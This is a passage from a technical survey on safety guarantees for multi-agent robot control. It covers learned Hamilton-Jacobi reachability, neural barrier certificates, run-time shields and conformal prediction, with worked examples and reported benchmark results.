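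In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng and Sahin (2026) replaced the differential equation with discrete time steps, so their method doesn't need accurate slopes of the learned function. They report accurate value functions for benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions and tested a learned safety filter on a physical model car. In *Contract2Reach*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) also use dynamic programming for high-dimensional problems.

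An 80-dimensional state could describe 26 planar vehicles, but the number of dimensions is only part of the difficulty. *Boundary Sampling* reports that DeepReach performs worst when the dynamics and constraints are complex, as they are in a dense team. *NeHMO* (2025) uses learned value functions so that several robot arms can plan their motions separately, and *Manifold-constrained Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learning for Decentralized Multi-Agent Motion Planning* (2025) also uses them for decentralised planning.

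A learned value function does not keep the guarantee. *ConDR* (2026) notes that the function is exact only if the residual is zero everywhere, whereas training only makes the residual small at the sampled states. The dangerous error is labelling an unsafe state safe. In the braking example, suppose the learned value is too high by 2 at a closing speed of 10 metres per second. The boundary then moves from 26 metres to 24, where even full braking can't prevent a collision under the worst disturbance.

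*ConDR* trains towards a function that never exceeds the true value, so that its unsafe tube would contain the true one. Training towards this property doesn't prove that the result has it. *CARe* does prove something, by computing a bound $\varepsilon$ on the error of the learned function. If $|V_\theta-V|\le\varepsilon$ everywhere in the region of interest, then

$$\{V_\theta\le-\varepsilon\}\;\subseteq\;\{V\le0\}\;\subseteq\;\{V_\theta\le\varepsilon\},$$

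and the set on the right is a sound over-approximation of the tube. Feng, Qiu and Bansal, like *From Global to Local* (2026), instead use samples to check the learned set, which gives a guarantee with a stated probability.

### Checking a policy that already exists

All these methods design a safe controller or find out whether one exists. A trained policy may still fail where a better controller would succeed. Suppose a policy in the braking example always brakes at 2 metres per second squared instead of 3. The worst disturbance leaves a net deceleration of 1, so at a closing speed of 10 metres per second the policy needs a gap of more than 51 metres. Between 26 and 51 metres, the game's solution correctly shows that the vehicle can avoid a violation, but this policy may still cause one. The game's tube is therefore only a lower bound on the set of states that are unsafe under any given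 policy.

To check a fixed policy, Lin and colleagues remove the choice of control from the game. The remaining players are the disturbance $d$ and the error $e$ in the vehicle's estimate of its own state. The system becomes $\dot x=f(x,\pi(x+e),d)$, and the equation for $V$ now contains

$$\min_{d,\,e}\;\nabla V\cdot f\big(x,\pi(x+e),d\big).$$

Finding this minimum exactly is hard when $\pi$ is a neural network, so they use α,β-CROWN to compute a box $\mathcal U(x)$ that contains every action the network could output for any allowed error, and let the adversary choose any action in it. This gives the adversary more freedom than it really has. Any error this introduces makes the computed value too low and the unsafe tube too large, so the result is sound apart from the grid's numerical error.

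The method also avoids inverting the network, because in continuous time the solver needs only the velocity at each state. Everett and colleagues described this inversion as the obstacle to backward analysis with discrete time steps.

In one test, a neural network that imitated a conventional controller drove a rover whose position error grows while its headlights are off. Bounding the network's outputs took about half an hour on a grid of 100 million points covering three state variables and time, and solving the equation took 20 seconds. If the rover starts outside the computed tube, it is safe for up to five seconds of darkness. Lin and colleagues also ran 10,000 random simulations of the conventional controller from every grid state, but these missed many of the unsafe states that solving the equation had revealed.

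In another test, a taxiing aircraft had to stay on the runway while a neural network estimated its sideways position and heading from camera images. The steering law was a simple formula. Lin and colleagues proved the aircraft safe for 20 seconds if the estimation errors stay within bounds that covered 99.68% of the errors on test images. With bounds that covered 99.7%, the same steering law was unsafe. The proof therefore depends on bounds that came from sampling, and 0.32% of the test errors fell outside them.

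Lin and colleagues also compared their method with NNV 2.0, a tool that computes enclosures step by step, on a rover whose network had two layers of 128 ReLUs. NNV's unsafe tube was 1.9 times as large after half a second and 3.2 times as large after 2.5 seconds. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, compared with 27 seconds for the Hamilton-Jacobi method on a graphics processor. But NNV computed a new box at every step, which causes the wrapping effect. A tighter setting reduced the ratio at one second from 2.4 to 2.0 but made the computation infeasible beyond one second. The comparison didn't include tools such as POLAR-Express that carry dependence across steps.

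### What several agents would require

Lin and colleagues tested only single vehicles with three state variables. Two planar vehicles would also need only three dimensions if each policy read only the other vehicle's relative position and heading. In the comparison with NNV, bounding the network at a million grid points took 17 seconds. At that rate, checking two copies of a similar policy should take about a minute.

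Most policies take more inputs than that. If each vehicle also steers towards its own goal, the two goal positions add four dimensions, and a policy with memory adds one for every number in its hidden state. The verifier can keep the grid small by letting the adversary choose these inputs at every moment, but then it must rule out failures in which a goal jumps from place to place. A third vehicle raises the number of grid points to $10^{12}$, and at the same rate, bounding the network's output at all of them would take more than six months.

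For larger teams, a verifier could check each pair of agents while an adversary chooses the states of all the others, as Dong and colleagues do in discrete time. If the policies are fixed and no behaviour of the other agents can make any pair collide, the whole team is safe. The pairwise results can be combined this way because a fixed policy leaves no choice about whom to avoid. The proof fails, however, if avoiding a third drone could ever make one drone hit another. In a dense team, that may be true of any policy that gives avoidance high priority.

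Lin and colleagues suggest using learned value functions to reach higher dimensions. For a team, this would require proving an error bound like the one in *CARe* over the whole joint state, and having sound bounds on every agent's policy. The error $e$ would also have to cover mistakes about the neighbours' positions, including those caused by late or missing reports.

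## Do learned barrier certificates guarantee safety for large teams?

A *barrier certificate* only has to satisfy inequalities, whereas a Hamilton-Jacobi value function must solve an equation at every state. Many functions can therefore serve as barrier certificates, and researchers can train a neural network to be one. They have tested learned certificates on teams of up to 1,024 agents.

### Three conditions

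Let $X_0$ be the set of starting states, $U$ the unsafe set and $\dot x=f(x,\pi(x))$ the closed loop. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, require a function $h$ with

$$h(x)\ge0\ \text{ on } X_0,\qquad h(x)<0\ \text{ on } U,\qquad \nabla h(x)\cdot f(x,\pi(x))+\alpha(h(x))\ge0\ \text{ wherever } h(x)\ge0.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$, usually $\alpha(h)=\lambda h$. The term $\nabla h\cdot f$ is the rate at which $h$ changes during a run, so the last inequality, the *rate condition*, limits how fast $h$ can fall, and this limit shrinks to zero as $h$ does. With $\alpha(h)=\lambda h$ it gives $h(x(t))\ge e^{-\lambda t}h(x(0))$, so $h$ never becomes negative if it starts nonnegative. The set where $h\ge0$ is therefore invariant, and since it contains no unsafe states,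 the safety guarantee has no time limit.

For the braking vehicle, the value function $h=z-1-s^2/4$ is such a certificate. Under the worst disturbance, $h$ changes at the rate $\tfrac s2(a-3)$, so with $\lambda=1$ the rate condition becomes $a\ge3-2h/s$. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the vehicle must brake fully when the gap is 26 metres and at no less than 2 metres per second squared when the gap is 31 metres. It need not brake when the gap is 41 metres.

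A *control barrier function* satisfies a weaker version of the rate condition, in which at least one allowed action must meet the inequality at each state. This proves that a safe action exists, but not that a trained policy takes one. Engineers can enforce the inequality with a *safety filter*, which replaces the policy's action with the nearest one that meets it. If the physics is linear in the action, the filter solves a quadratic program.

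### From one agent's certificate to the team

A single certificate for the whole team would need every agent's state as input. Qin and colleagues instead give each agent a certificate $h_i$ that reads only its own state and its neighbours' states. It must be nonnegative at the start, negative whenever agent $i$ is too close to a neighbour, and satisfy

$$\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x^i}\,\dot x^i+\sum_{j\in N_i}\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x^j}\,\dot x^j+\alpha(h_i)\ge0\qquad\text{wherever } h_i\ge0.$$

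These local certificates imply team safety because their minimum, $h=\min_i h_i$, is a barrier certificate for the joint state. It is nonnegative at the start and negative whenever any two agents are too close. Its rate of change at any moment is that of whichever $h_i is then smallest, and that $h_i$ satisfies the inequality. The argument isn't circular, even though the agents rely on one another, because it treats all the certificates at the same instant.

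It does assume that every agent complies. The sum contains $\dot x^j$, the neighbours' motion, which depends on their policies. If one drone fails or runs different software, its neighbours' inequalities may no longer hold.

The neighbours' actions also depend on their own neighbours. Chiu and colleagues' drones each respond to the two nearest others, so checking one drone's inequality can involve seven drones and 126 state variables, whatever the size of the team.

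### When a neighbour comes into range

The argument also holds only if each $h_i$ changes continuously. Suppose a certificate depends only on drones within 5 metres. When a fast drone comes within that distance, the certificate's value might drop instantly from 2 to −1, even if the rate condition held at every moment before and after.

The networks of Qin and colleagues take the maximum of each feature over all neighbours, so they accept any number of neighbours in any order. Qin and colleagues note that the certificate's time derivative exists at almost every moment, and rely on a theory of non-smooth barrier functions for the exceptions. But a function can have a derivative at almost every moment and still jump below zero.

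Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, rule it out by definition. In their *graph control barrier function*, a neighbour at the edge of the sensing range $R$ must have no influence on the certificate's value or slope. One suitable form is

$$h_i=\xi_1\Big(\sum_{j\in N_i}w(x^i,x^j)\,\xi_2(x^i,x^j)\Big),$$

where the weight $w$ and its slope fall to zero at distance $R$, so neighbours fade in and out. Zhang and colleagues prove that $h_i$ then changes smoothly when the neighbours change, and that one such function certifies teams of any size.

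This theorem does not strictly apply to the trained network, for two reasons. First, the definition requires the rate condition to hold for every team size. Training with eight agents can't establish that, because an agent in a dense crowd may have more neighbours than the training team had members. Second, the network computes its weights with a softmax, whose outputs are always positive, so the weights can approach zero at distance $R$ but never reach it. Zhang and colleagues plotted the weights for several runs and saw them approach zero, although nothing in the training signal encouraged this. The smoothness condition therefore holds only approximately, and the evidence for that is empirical.

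Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas (2025), in *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions*, build further symmetries into the graph networks. When an agent's whole neighbourhood is rotated, for instance, the certificate stays the same and the action rotates too. They report better safety and task success than earlier methods in simulation, including on larger and denser swarms. The symmetry comes from the network's structure, so it holds for any weights, but they still train the certificate on samples.

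### When the actuators are too weak

A function can look like a sensible certificate but impose a condition that no action can satisfy. For the braking vehicle, one such function is the spare distance, $h=z-1$, whose rate is $-s$ however hard the vehicle brakes. At a gap of 5 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the vehicle hasn't collided yet but can't avoid it, and the left side of the rate condition is $-10+4=-6$ whatever the vehicle does.

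According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier methods made this mistake by training certificates to be positive at every collision-free state. Their method labels a state as safe only if the current policy avoids collisions for the next 32 steps from that state. It labels collisions as unsafe and leaves all other states unlabelled. In most of their tests 32 steps is about one second, so a state that leads to a collision after that can still be labelled safe. With a look-ahead of four steps, the safety rate dropped. With 64 steps, no agent collided in that test and 98% reached their goals.

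Zinage, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Safe and Scalable Multi-Agent Control under Limited Actuation*, treat the action as part of the state so that one certificate can limit both motion and action. They say the learned part gives only probabilistic guarantees, so an agent that predicts a collision switches to an optimiser that plans a short way ahead under the certificate's constraints. Safety then depends on the optimiser finding a solution in time.

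A robot's actuators can also be strong enough to avoid each neighbour separately but not all of them at once, as when a vehicle is caught between two others. The safety filter then has no solution. Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, give an exact test for whether any action satisfies all the constraints, which compares what the constraints require with what the actuators can supply. They also divide responsibility for avoiding collisions among the robots so that the most constrained robot has as much freedom to act as possible.

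In 320 paired simulations, this division reduced the share of control steps without a solution from about 50% to 6.2%. Runs with a safety violation fell from 118 of 160 to 24 of 160, which is still 15%. In 94% of 52 conflicts, the method identified an interaction whose relaxation made the problem solvable again.

### Training the policy and the certificate together

Qin and colleagues train both networks to reduce the same loss. For each agent it is

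$$\sum_{\text{start}}[\gamma-h_i]_+ +\sum_{\text{unsafe}}[\gamma+h_i]_+ +\sum_{h_i\ge0}\big[\gamma-\dot h_i-\alpha(h_i)\big]_+,\qquad\gamma=0.01,$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative numbers by zero. Each sum penalises violations of one barrier condition at sampled states, and the margin $\gamma$ asks for slightly more than the condition requires. A further term keeps the actions close to those of a simple controller that steers towards the goal. The method estimates $\dot h_i$ from two successive simulation steps, so it needs no formula for the neighbours' motion. It then runs the updated policy to collect new samples and repeats.

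The certificate remains useful after training. If an action violates the rate condition during a test, an optional refinement step adjusts the action to reduce the violation. Qin and colleagues trained with eight drones and tested with up to 1,024. In a simulated maze, they found:

| Drones | Safety rate without refinement | Safety rate with refinement | Steps refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.99% | 99.99% | 1.5% |
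| 8 | 99.99% | 99.99% | 9.6% |
| 32 | 98.69% | 99.87% | 14.2% |
| 1,024 | 97.41% | 99.56% | 16.6% |

The safety rate is the average share of time that an agent spends at a safe distance from the others. With 1,024 drones, a rate of 99.56% means that four or five drones are too close to something at a typical moment. The last column is better evidence about the certificate, because it shows how often the rate condition failed and triggered the refinement step. This happened in almost a tenth of the steps even with eight drones, the number used in training. The learned functions therefore helped guide the drones to safe actions, but they were not valid certificates.

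With 32 agents, the method was clearly safer than three reinforcement-learning methods (MADDPG, PIC and MAMPS), and in the drone tasks it was also clearly safer than the planner S2M2. Qin and colleagues enlarged the area as they added agents, so the agents were no more crowded than in training.

The simple goal-seeking controller ignores collisions, so imitating it conflicts with safety. GCBF+ instead trains the policy to imitate the actions closest to that controller's that also satisfy the learned certificate. It finds these actions during training by solving a quadratic program for the whole team. In operation, each agent needs only its own observations. Training with eight agents took about three hours on one graphics card.

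Zhang and colleagues also use a stricter safety rate, the share of agents that never collide during a run. They increased the team from 8 to 1,024 agents in a fixed area, making it 128 times as dense. With over 1,000 agents, more than 80% stayed safe. In a less crowded setting with 1,024 agents and 128 obstacles, over 98% reached their goals without a collision, though up to 20 agents could still have collided or not reached their goals.

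The hand-designed filter that plans for all agents together exceeded the computing limits with more than 32 agents. Of the other methods that Zhang and colleagues ran at full size, the reinforcement-learning method InforMARL performed best. GCBF+ had success rates about 45% higher than InforMARL on car-like vehicles and realistic drone models.

For one simple model, however, a hand-designed certificate that accounts for the acceleration limit was close to 100% safe. Its agents braked as hard as they could whenever the filter had no solution, so few reached their goals. GCBF+ agents also have trouble reaching their goals in crowds because they block one another. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026), which uses GCBF+ as its controller, leaves obstacles out of its scalability analysis because of these deadlocks.

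In hardware tests, six drones swapped places in 32 trials without a collision. If the trials were independent, this supports a failure rate below about 9% with 95% confidence. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) later removed the need for known physics and a goal-seeking controller in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*. Their evidence again came from simulations.

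### Why samples are not a proof

Sampling can miss the states where a certificate fails, as the braking vehicle shows. Suppose training produces $h=z-1-s^2/6$, which underestimates the braking distance. At 10 metres per second, $h$ is positive at any gap above 17.7 metres, although the vehicle needs more than 26 metres. With $\lambda=1$, full braking at this speed satisfies the rate condition at every gap above 21 metres and fails it only between 17.7 and 21 metres.

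A sample at 22 metres therefore passes all the conditions, yet under the worst disturbance the vehicle can't avoid a violation from there. Within half a second, it enters the thin layer of states where the rate condition fails. Passing the check at one state doesn't show that the state is safe unless the condition also holds everywhere the run may go next. The training samples come from runs of the policy, so if the policy is careful, few of them would fall in the layer where the error appears.

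However, Qin and colleagues use samples to bound the probability that a randomly drawn run violates the conditions. The bound shrinks as the number of training runs grows, but it contains an unspecified constant, so it doesn't yield a number. It also assumes that the training runs satisfy all the conditions with a margin and that test runs come from the same distribution as the training runs. They expect the difference between the two distributions to become negligible as training converges, but leave a systematic analysis to future work.

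A proof has to cover every state in a region. The survey by Marzari and colleagues concludes that learned certificates shift the verification problem to the certificate network, which must itself be verified.

### Checking a neural certificate

A verifier must show that $h<0$ throughout the unsafe set and that the rate condition holds wherever $h \ge 0$. The rate condition makes this harder than an ordinary network check because it contains the network's gradient multiplied by the system's dynamics. SMT solvers, which decide logical formulas that include arithmetic, and mixed-integer programs can both search directly for a violation. According to Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, both scale poorly as the network grows.

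Vertovec and colleagues extend CROWN-style linear bounds to the gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of one matrix per layer, so the method has to bound products of uncertain numbers. If $a\ge\underline a$ and $b\ge\underline b$, then $(a-\underline a)(b-\underline b)\ge0$, which rearranges to

$$ab\;\ge\;\underline a\,b+a\,\underline b-\underline a\,\underline b .$$

The right-hand side is linear in $a$ and $b$, so the method can substitute linear bounds for each and continue to the next layer. It encloses the physics in a linear function plus an error interval, then combines these bounds into one linear lower bound on the rate condition. If this bound is nonnegative on a region, the condition holds there. The regions are triangles or their higher-dimensional counterparts, and the method splits an undecided region across its longest edge. The method can also prove that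 a certificate is invalid.

The method verified all six of its test cases. On two networks with two layers of 64 units, it took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while the SMT solver dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. Verifying the largest network, which had layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, took 145 seconds, and dReal timed out on it. The slowest case had only two layers of 64 units but took 36 minutes and required more than three million regions. The systems had two to four state variables. For systems with control inputs, these proofs show only that a safe action exists at each state.

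A certificate for a dense team is much larger. The GCBF+ certificate network uses 1,280 hidden units for each neighbour it processes, while the largest network that Vertovec and colleagues verified has 512 in total. In the planar tests, the sensing range is five times the minimum distance between agents, so roughly 90 neighbours can fit within it. Each neighbour adds four relative state variables, so checking every permitted neighbourhood would involve about 360 dimensions, without counting the neighbours' own neighbours.

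### Has anyone checked a certificate for hundreds of agents?

None of the large tests above is such a check. Qin and colleagues state that their method can't guarantee complete safety, because conditions that hold on all training samples may fail elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues claim a proof for teams of any size, but it applies to functions that meet their definition. They write that formal verification of the trained network is "difficult, if not impossible", and cite the NP-completeness of network verification. Zinage and colleagues, who report simulations with up to 1,000 agents, base their safety claim on the optimiser rather than on the learned certificate.

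Compositional certificates are a more promising target for verifiers because each check involves only part of the team. *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* (2023) applies the idea to stability, meaning that the system settles at its target. It learns one function per subsystem from finitely many samples but does not verify the functions, so it calls them "candidate" functions. Reusing them in a larger network requires a strong symmetry condition.

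Zhou and colleagues go further and include verification in the training loop. Their safety condition links each agent's certificate to those of its current neighbours:

$$\dot h_i\;\ge\;\mu_{ii}h_i+\sum_{j\in N_i}\mu_{ij}h_j,\qquad \mu_{ij}\ge0\ \text{ for } j\ne i.$$

If all the certificates are nonnegative and $h_i$ reaches zero, the right-hand side is nonnegative, so $h_i$ can't fall any further. Because the weights $\mu_{ij}$ can't be negative, the neighbours' terms never loosen the requirement inside the safe set. Unlike GCBF+, the definition doesn't use fading weights, so the proof must find another way to rule out a jump in $h_i$ when a neighbour comes into range.

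A network verifier searches for states that violate the conditions, allowing for a bounded error in the model of the physics. Training then continues on the counterexamples until the verifier finds none. To handle larger teams, Zhou and colleagues verify a small system and copy its policies and certificates to a larger one whose parts have the same structure. A few small checks could in principle prove safety for hundreds of agents. But the proof applies to the larger system only if the checks covered every neighbourhood that can arise there, including the most crowded.

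## Can a run-time shield block unsafe joint actions?

A *shield* checks a policy's actions during operation and forbids or replaces any that could lead to a violation, so the policy itself doesn't need to be verified. The safety filters described earlier do this for continuous actions. Most shields instead use a model with finitely many states and actions, so a computer can work out in advance which actions are safe in each state.

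### Building a shield

Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard construction, a discrete counterpart of the Hamilton-Jacobi game, played between the agent and its environment. Given a model and a set of unsafe states, the algorithm works backward:

1. Mark every unsafe state as dangerous.
2. Mark any other state as dangerous if, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond in a way that leads to a dangerous state.
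3. Repeat step 2 until it marks no new states.

The unmarked states form the *winning region*. In each one, the agent has at least one action that keeps it in the region whatever the environment does, and the shield allows only those actions.

For example, suppose a car moves up to three cells per step and must not cross a stop line. Before each move, it can change its speed by one cell per step. At speed 2 with no cells left, it will cross the line even if it brakes, so the first round marks this state. The second round marks speed 3 with two cells left, because braking leads to the first marked state and not braking crosses the line. At speed 3 with five cells left, the shield therefore makes the car brake, although it could hold its speed for another step without crossing the line. With six cells left, it may hold its speed.

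This calculation doesn't use the policy, so the same shield works for a network of any size, with or without memory, even while the network is still training. But the model must be correct.

A *pre-shield* gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, while a *post-shield* lets the policy choose freely and replaces unsafe choices. Penalising collisions during training is simpler than either but does not guarantee that agents avoid them. When ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues raised the collision penalty for agents that learned independently, some collisions remained, and on two of four maps the agents stopped trying to reach their targets (*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, 2021).

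If the environment can always force a violation, a shield can instead limit risk by allowing an action if the agent can still keep the probability of a violation within the next $h$ steps below a threshold. This doesn't bound the risk of a whole run, because the agent can take a small permitted risk at every step. Koenighofer and colleagues give an example in which the agent stays within a 10% limit over four steps only if it takes a risky action at most once, but the shield permits that action every time.

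### Two agents at a junction

Suppose two agents arrive at a junction that has room for only one of them.

| | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 waits** | safe | safe |
| **Agent 1 goes** | safe | collision |

A central shield that receives both agents' intended actions needs to block only the collision. Without communication, each agent needs its own set of allowed actions, $R^1$ and $R^2$, and every combination of the two must be safe. The allowed combinations form a *local action rectangle*, $R^1\times R^2$. The three safe cells in the table form an L, so any rectangle that contains all three also contains the collision.

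If each agent may do only what is safe regardless of the other's choice, both must wait forever. The largest safe rectangles contain two cells, and in each, one agent may choose while the other must wait. The agents can use such a rectangle only if they agree beforehand who has the right of way.

Some rules leave agents even less freedom. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) gives an example in which an even number of agents must choose a certain action. If any one agent changes its choice, the number becomes odd, so a shield without communication has to prescribe every agent's choice.

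### Central and factored shields

The central shield of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues checks the joint action at every step and replaces an unsafe one with a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible. In tests with two agents on four grid maps, the shield prevented all collisions, and on three of the maps the agents also earned more reward than without it.

The difficulty is again the size of the joint problem. With five actions each, two agents have 25 joint actions and four have 625. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on their maps.

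*Factored* shielding divides the map into blocks, each with its own shield. An agent can cross a border only if the shield it is leaving and the shield it is joining both allow the move. Otherwise, it stays where it is. With this method, four agents with neural policies had no collisions in 20,000 training episodes. Without shields, they had about 207 in one task and 14,419 in the other.

Factored shields can reduce performance because agents may have to wait at the borders between blocks. On one map, the average reward was 38 with factored shields and 74 with a central one. The method also assumes that an agent can always stay put, which a fast drone can't do. Agents in the same block still have to coordinate. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) point out in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* that splitting the map saves little unless few agents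 interact at a time.

### Shields without communication

Melcer and colleagues convert a central shield into a separate shield for each agent. In each state, their algorithm starts from one safe joint action and tries to add actions one agent at a time. It accepts an action only if every new combination is safe. At the junction, it might start with both agents waiting. It can then allow agent 1 to go, but it must then forbid agent 2 from going, because both might go at once. The agent whose "go" action is tried first therefore gets the right of way.

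Each agent must also be able to work out the shield's next state without knowing what the others did. The algorithm rejects actions that would make the next state ambiguous. It also assumes that all agents observe the same safety-relevant information, such as their relative positions. A later paper, *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (2024), addresses teams that don't meet this assumption.

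For two agents on a grid, the central shield allowed an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions and the separate shields allowed 22.07. The averages are high partly because agents that are far apart can do almost anything. When agents are close together, the separate shields let at most one enter a contested area. There were no violations, and rewards with the separate shields were usually close to those with a central shield. But the algorithm needs a central shield as its starting point, so it can't handle larger teams than a central shield can.

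Brorholt and colleagues avoid the central shield by building each agent's shield from its own observations. In their platoon, each car has to keep the gap to the car ahead between 0 and 200 metres. Its shield can't guarantee this alone, because if the car behind hits it, both cars stop and it can no longer control the gap ahead. They therefore build each shield on the assumption that the cars behind keep their own gaps within the range. The rearmost car's shield needs no such assumption, so these contracts form a one-way chain.

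The computation of a central shield for three cars, two of them controlled, was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. On a smaller problem with a maximum gap of 50 metres, a central shield took 78 minutes to compute, while separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full range of gaps, a shield for one car took 6.5 seconds to compute, and all nine controlled cars in a ten-car platoon could use copies of it.

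Brorholt and colleagues scored each episode by adding up the gaps between cars, so a lower score is better. Their shielded policies, which were not neural networks, scored as low as 26,435. The best unshielded neural policy scored 16,854, but it did so by driving very close to the car ahead and risking a crash. Many other unshielded policies scored above 100,000, mainly because of penalties for unsafe states.

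The ordered method requires someone to write suitable guarantees by hand and order the agents. It doesn't cover agents that each need the other's cooperation to meet their own guarantees.

### Contracts that rely on each other

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026) removes the need for an order. Its contracts give each agent one promise, written in temporal logic, and the promises together must imply the team's safety rule. At the junction, agent 2 could promise to always wait, which would leave agent 1 free to go.

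For each promise, the method builds a small monitor that records whether the agent has broken it. A state $x$ now consists of the environment's state and the states of all the monitors. The method starts with $W_0$, the set of all such states, and repeatedly removes those it can't keep safe:

$$W_{k+1}=\{x : x \text{ breaks no promise, and some non-empty rectangle at } x \text{ leads only into } W_k\}.$$

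A rectangle consists of one set of allowed actions for each agent. It "leads only into $W_k$" if every joint action in it leads to a state in $W_k$, however the environment responds. The process ends when it removes no more states. If the starting state remains, the contract is certified, and each agent receives its own set of allowed actions from the rectangle.

The agents can rely on each other's promises because this calculation checks all the promises together, and the remaining set is an invariant of the shielded team. At run time, the agents don't need to communicate if each can work out its own list from what it has observed.

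The resulting shields are separate, but the calculation covers the joint state of the whole team as well as the monitors. It therefore grows with the number of agents much as the calculation for a central shield does. The calculation by Brorholt and colleagues does not grow this way.

The method also searches for contracts automatically. Before training, it tries combinations of short formulas and keeps those it can certify. During training, it treats each certified contract $C$ as an option with an uncertain payoff. It uses one contract for five or ten episodes, measures the team's reward, and then picks the contract with the highest value of

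$$\hat\mu_C+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\log(1+\max\{1,N\})}{N_C}}.$$

Here $\hat\mu_C$ is the contract's average reward, $N_C$ is the number of times the team has used it, and $N$ is the total for all contracts. The second term favours contracts with few recent trials, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Older results get less weight because the policies keep improving. The contract changes only between episodes, and every option is certified, so a poor choice can reduce the reward but can't break the safety rule.

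The experiments covered six small environments:

| Environment | Learning agents | Safety rule | Contracts considered | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | 2 | keep gaps within limits | 12,001 | 22 |
| Connector | 2 | keep reserved routes clear | 4,097 | 81 |
| Flatland (trains) | 2 | avoid deadlock | 4,097 | 337 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 2 | never try to lift food without enough help | 4,097 | 390 |
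| Pressure Plate | 3 | keep the runner's way back open | 2 | 1 |
| RWARE (warehouse) | 2 | don't block a robot making a delivery | 1,369 | 16 |

In Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through to the goal. The holders guarantee that they will stay on their plates until the runner arrives. Without that guarantee, the runner's shield has to keep it out of the doorways. The holders can keep their guarantees whatever the runner does, so this contract isn't really circular, and an ordered method could probably handle it too.

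The paper compares 15 learning algorithms, with three runs of a million steps for each setting. The proof rules out violations by the contract-shielded agents within the model, both during and after training. Where ordinary separate shields existed (they did not in Connector or RWARE), the learning curves show that agents with contract shields earned higher rewards than agents with ordinary ones, and approached the rewards of a centrally controlled team with a central shield.

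But these ordinary shields are a weak baseline, because they must keep an agent safe against anything its teammates might do, including actions that the teammates' own shields would forbid. The method of Melcer and colleagues considers only the actions that the shields allow, and it finds at least one joint action wherever a central shield exists. That method was not among the 15 algorithms, so the experiments don't show how much contracts improve on a fixed right of way.

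### When the model is wrong or no safe action remains

Getting the model right is hard. Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions with "subtle but serious bugs" before they arrived at accurate ones. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, allow for uncertainty by building shields that are safe for all transition probabilities in a set. If that set comes from samples, the guarantee holds only with a stated probability. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* learns the shield itself, for cases where engineers have neither a model nor a safety specification.

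The models also have to be small. Koenighofer and colleagues report that shields can handle environments with billions of states, partly because a model can leave out anything irrelevant to safety. But the shield Melcer and colleagues built for just two agents with momentum on a grid had 170,348 states before they removed redundant ones. Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated shielding mainly in small, discrete problems. If the real motion is continuous, the proof holds for it only if the discrete model includes every move the real agents can make.

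If the model is right and the team starts in the winning region, a central shield always has a safe action available. But a gust stronger than the model allows can push the team out of that region, where no action is guaranteed to be safe. Koenighofer and colleagues say that when no safe action exists, the practical solution is to lower the safety requirement if possible.

Separate shields can run out of safe actions more easily because each agent may know too little about the others. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, tested this with three agents on a 4 by 4 grid with nine obstacles. The agents couldn't communicate and chose at random among the actions their shields allowed:

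| Shield | How far agents see | Collision | No guaranteed safe action | All reach their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| Cautious | 1 cell | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Permissive | 1 cell | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| Permissive | 2 cells | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

The cautious shield always had a safe action available, but it often kept agents in place, so they almost never reached their targets. The permissive shield let them move but often could no longer guarantee that any action was safe. A real team would need a fallback for those cases, such as an emergency stop, and the fallback would need its own safety proof.

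## What can sampling and conformal prediction guarantee?

A shield needs a correct model of every move the agents can make. *Conformal prediction* needs only sample runs of the closed loop, so it works for policies of any size and for physics that engineers can simulate but can't write down. It gives a bound that holds with a chosen probability, which is weaker than a proof.

### From sample runs to a radius

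Suppose a team of drones flies the same kind of mission many times, with random starting positions and random wind. An engineer first builds a predictor that forecasts every drone's position at every step from the starting positions. It may be a neural network or a simple formula, and its forecasts may be poor. *Split* conformal prediction then measures its errors on separate runs:

1. Run the team $n$ times. Score each run by the largest distance, at any step, between any drone and its predicted position.
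2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Use the score with rank $k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$ as the radius $r$, where $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of error.

With $n=99$ and $\delta=0.05$, the radius $r$ is the 95th smallest score. In a new run, all the drones stay within $r$ of their predicted positions at every step with probability at least 95%. If two predicted paths are always more than $d+2r$ apart, the two drones stay more than $d$ apart whenever the bound holds.

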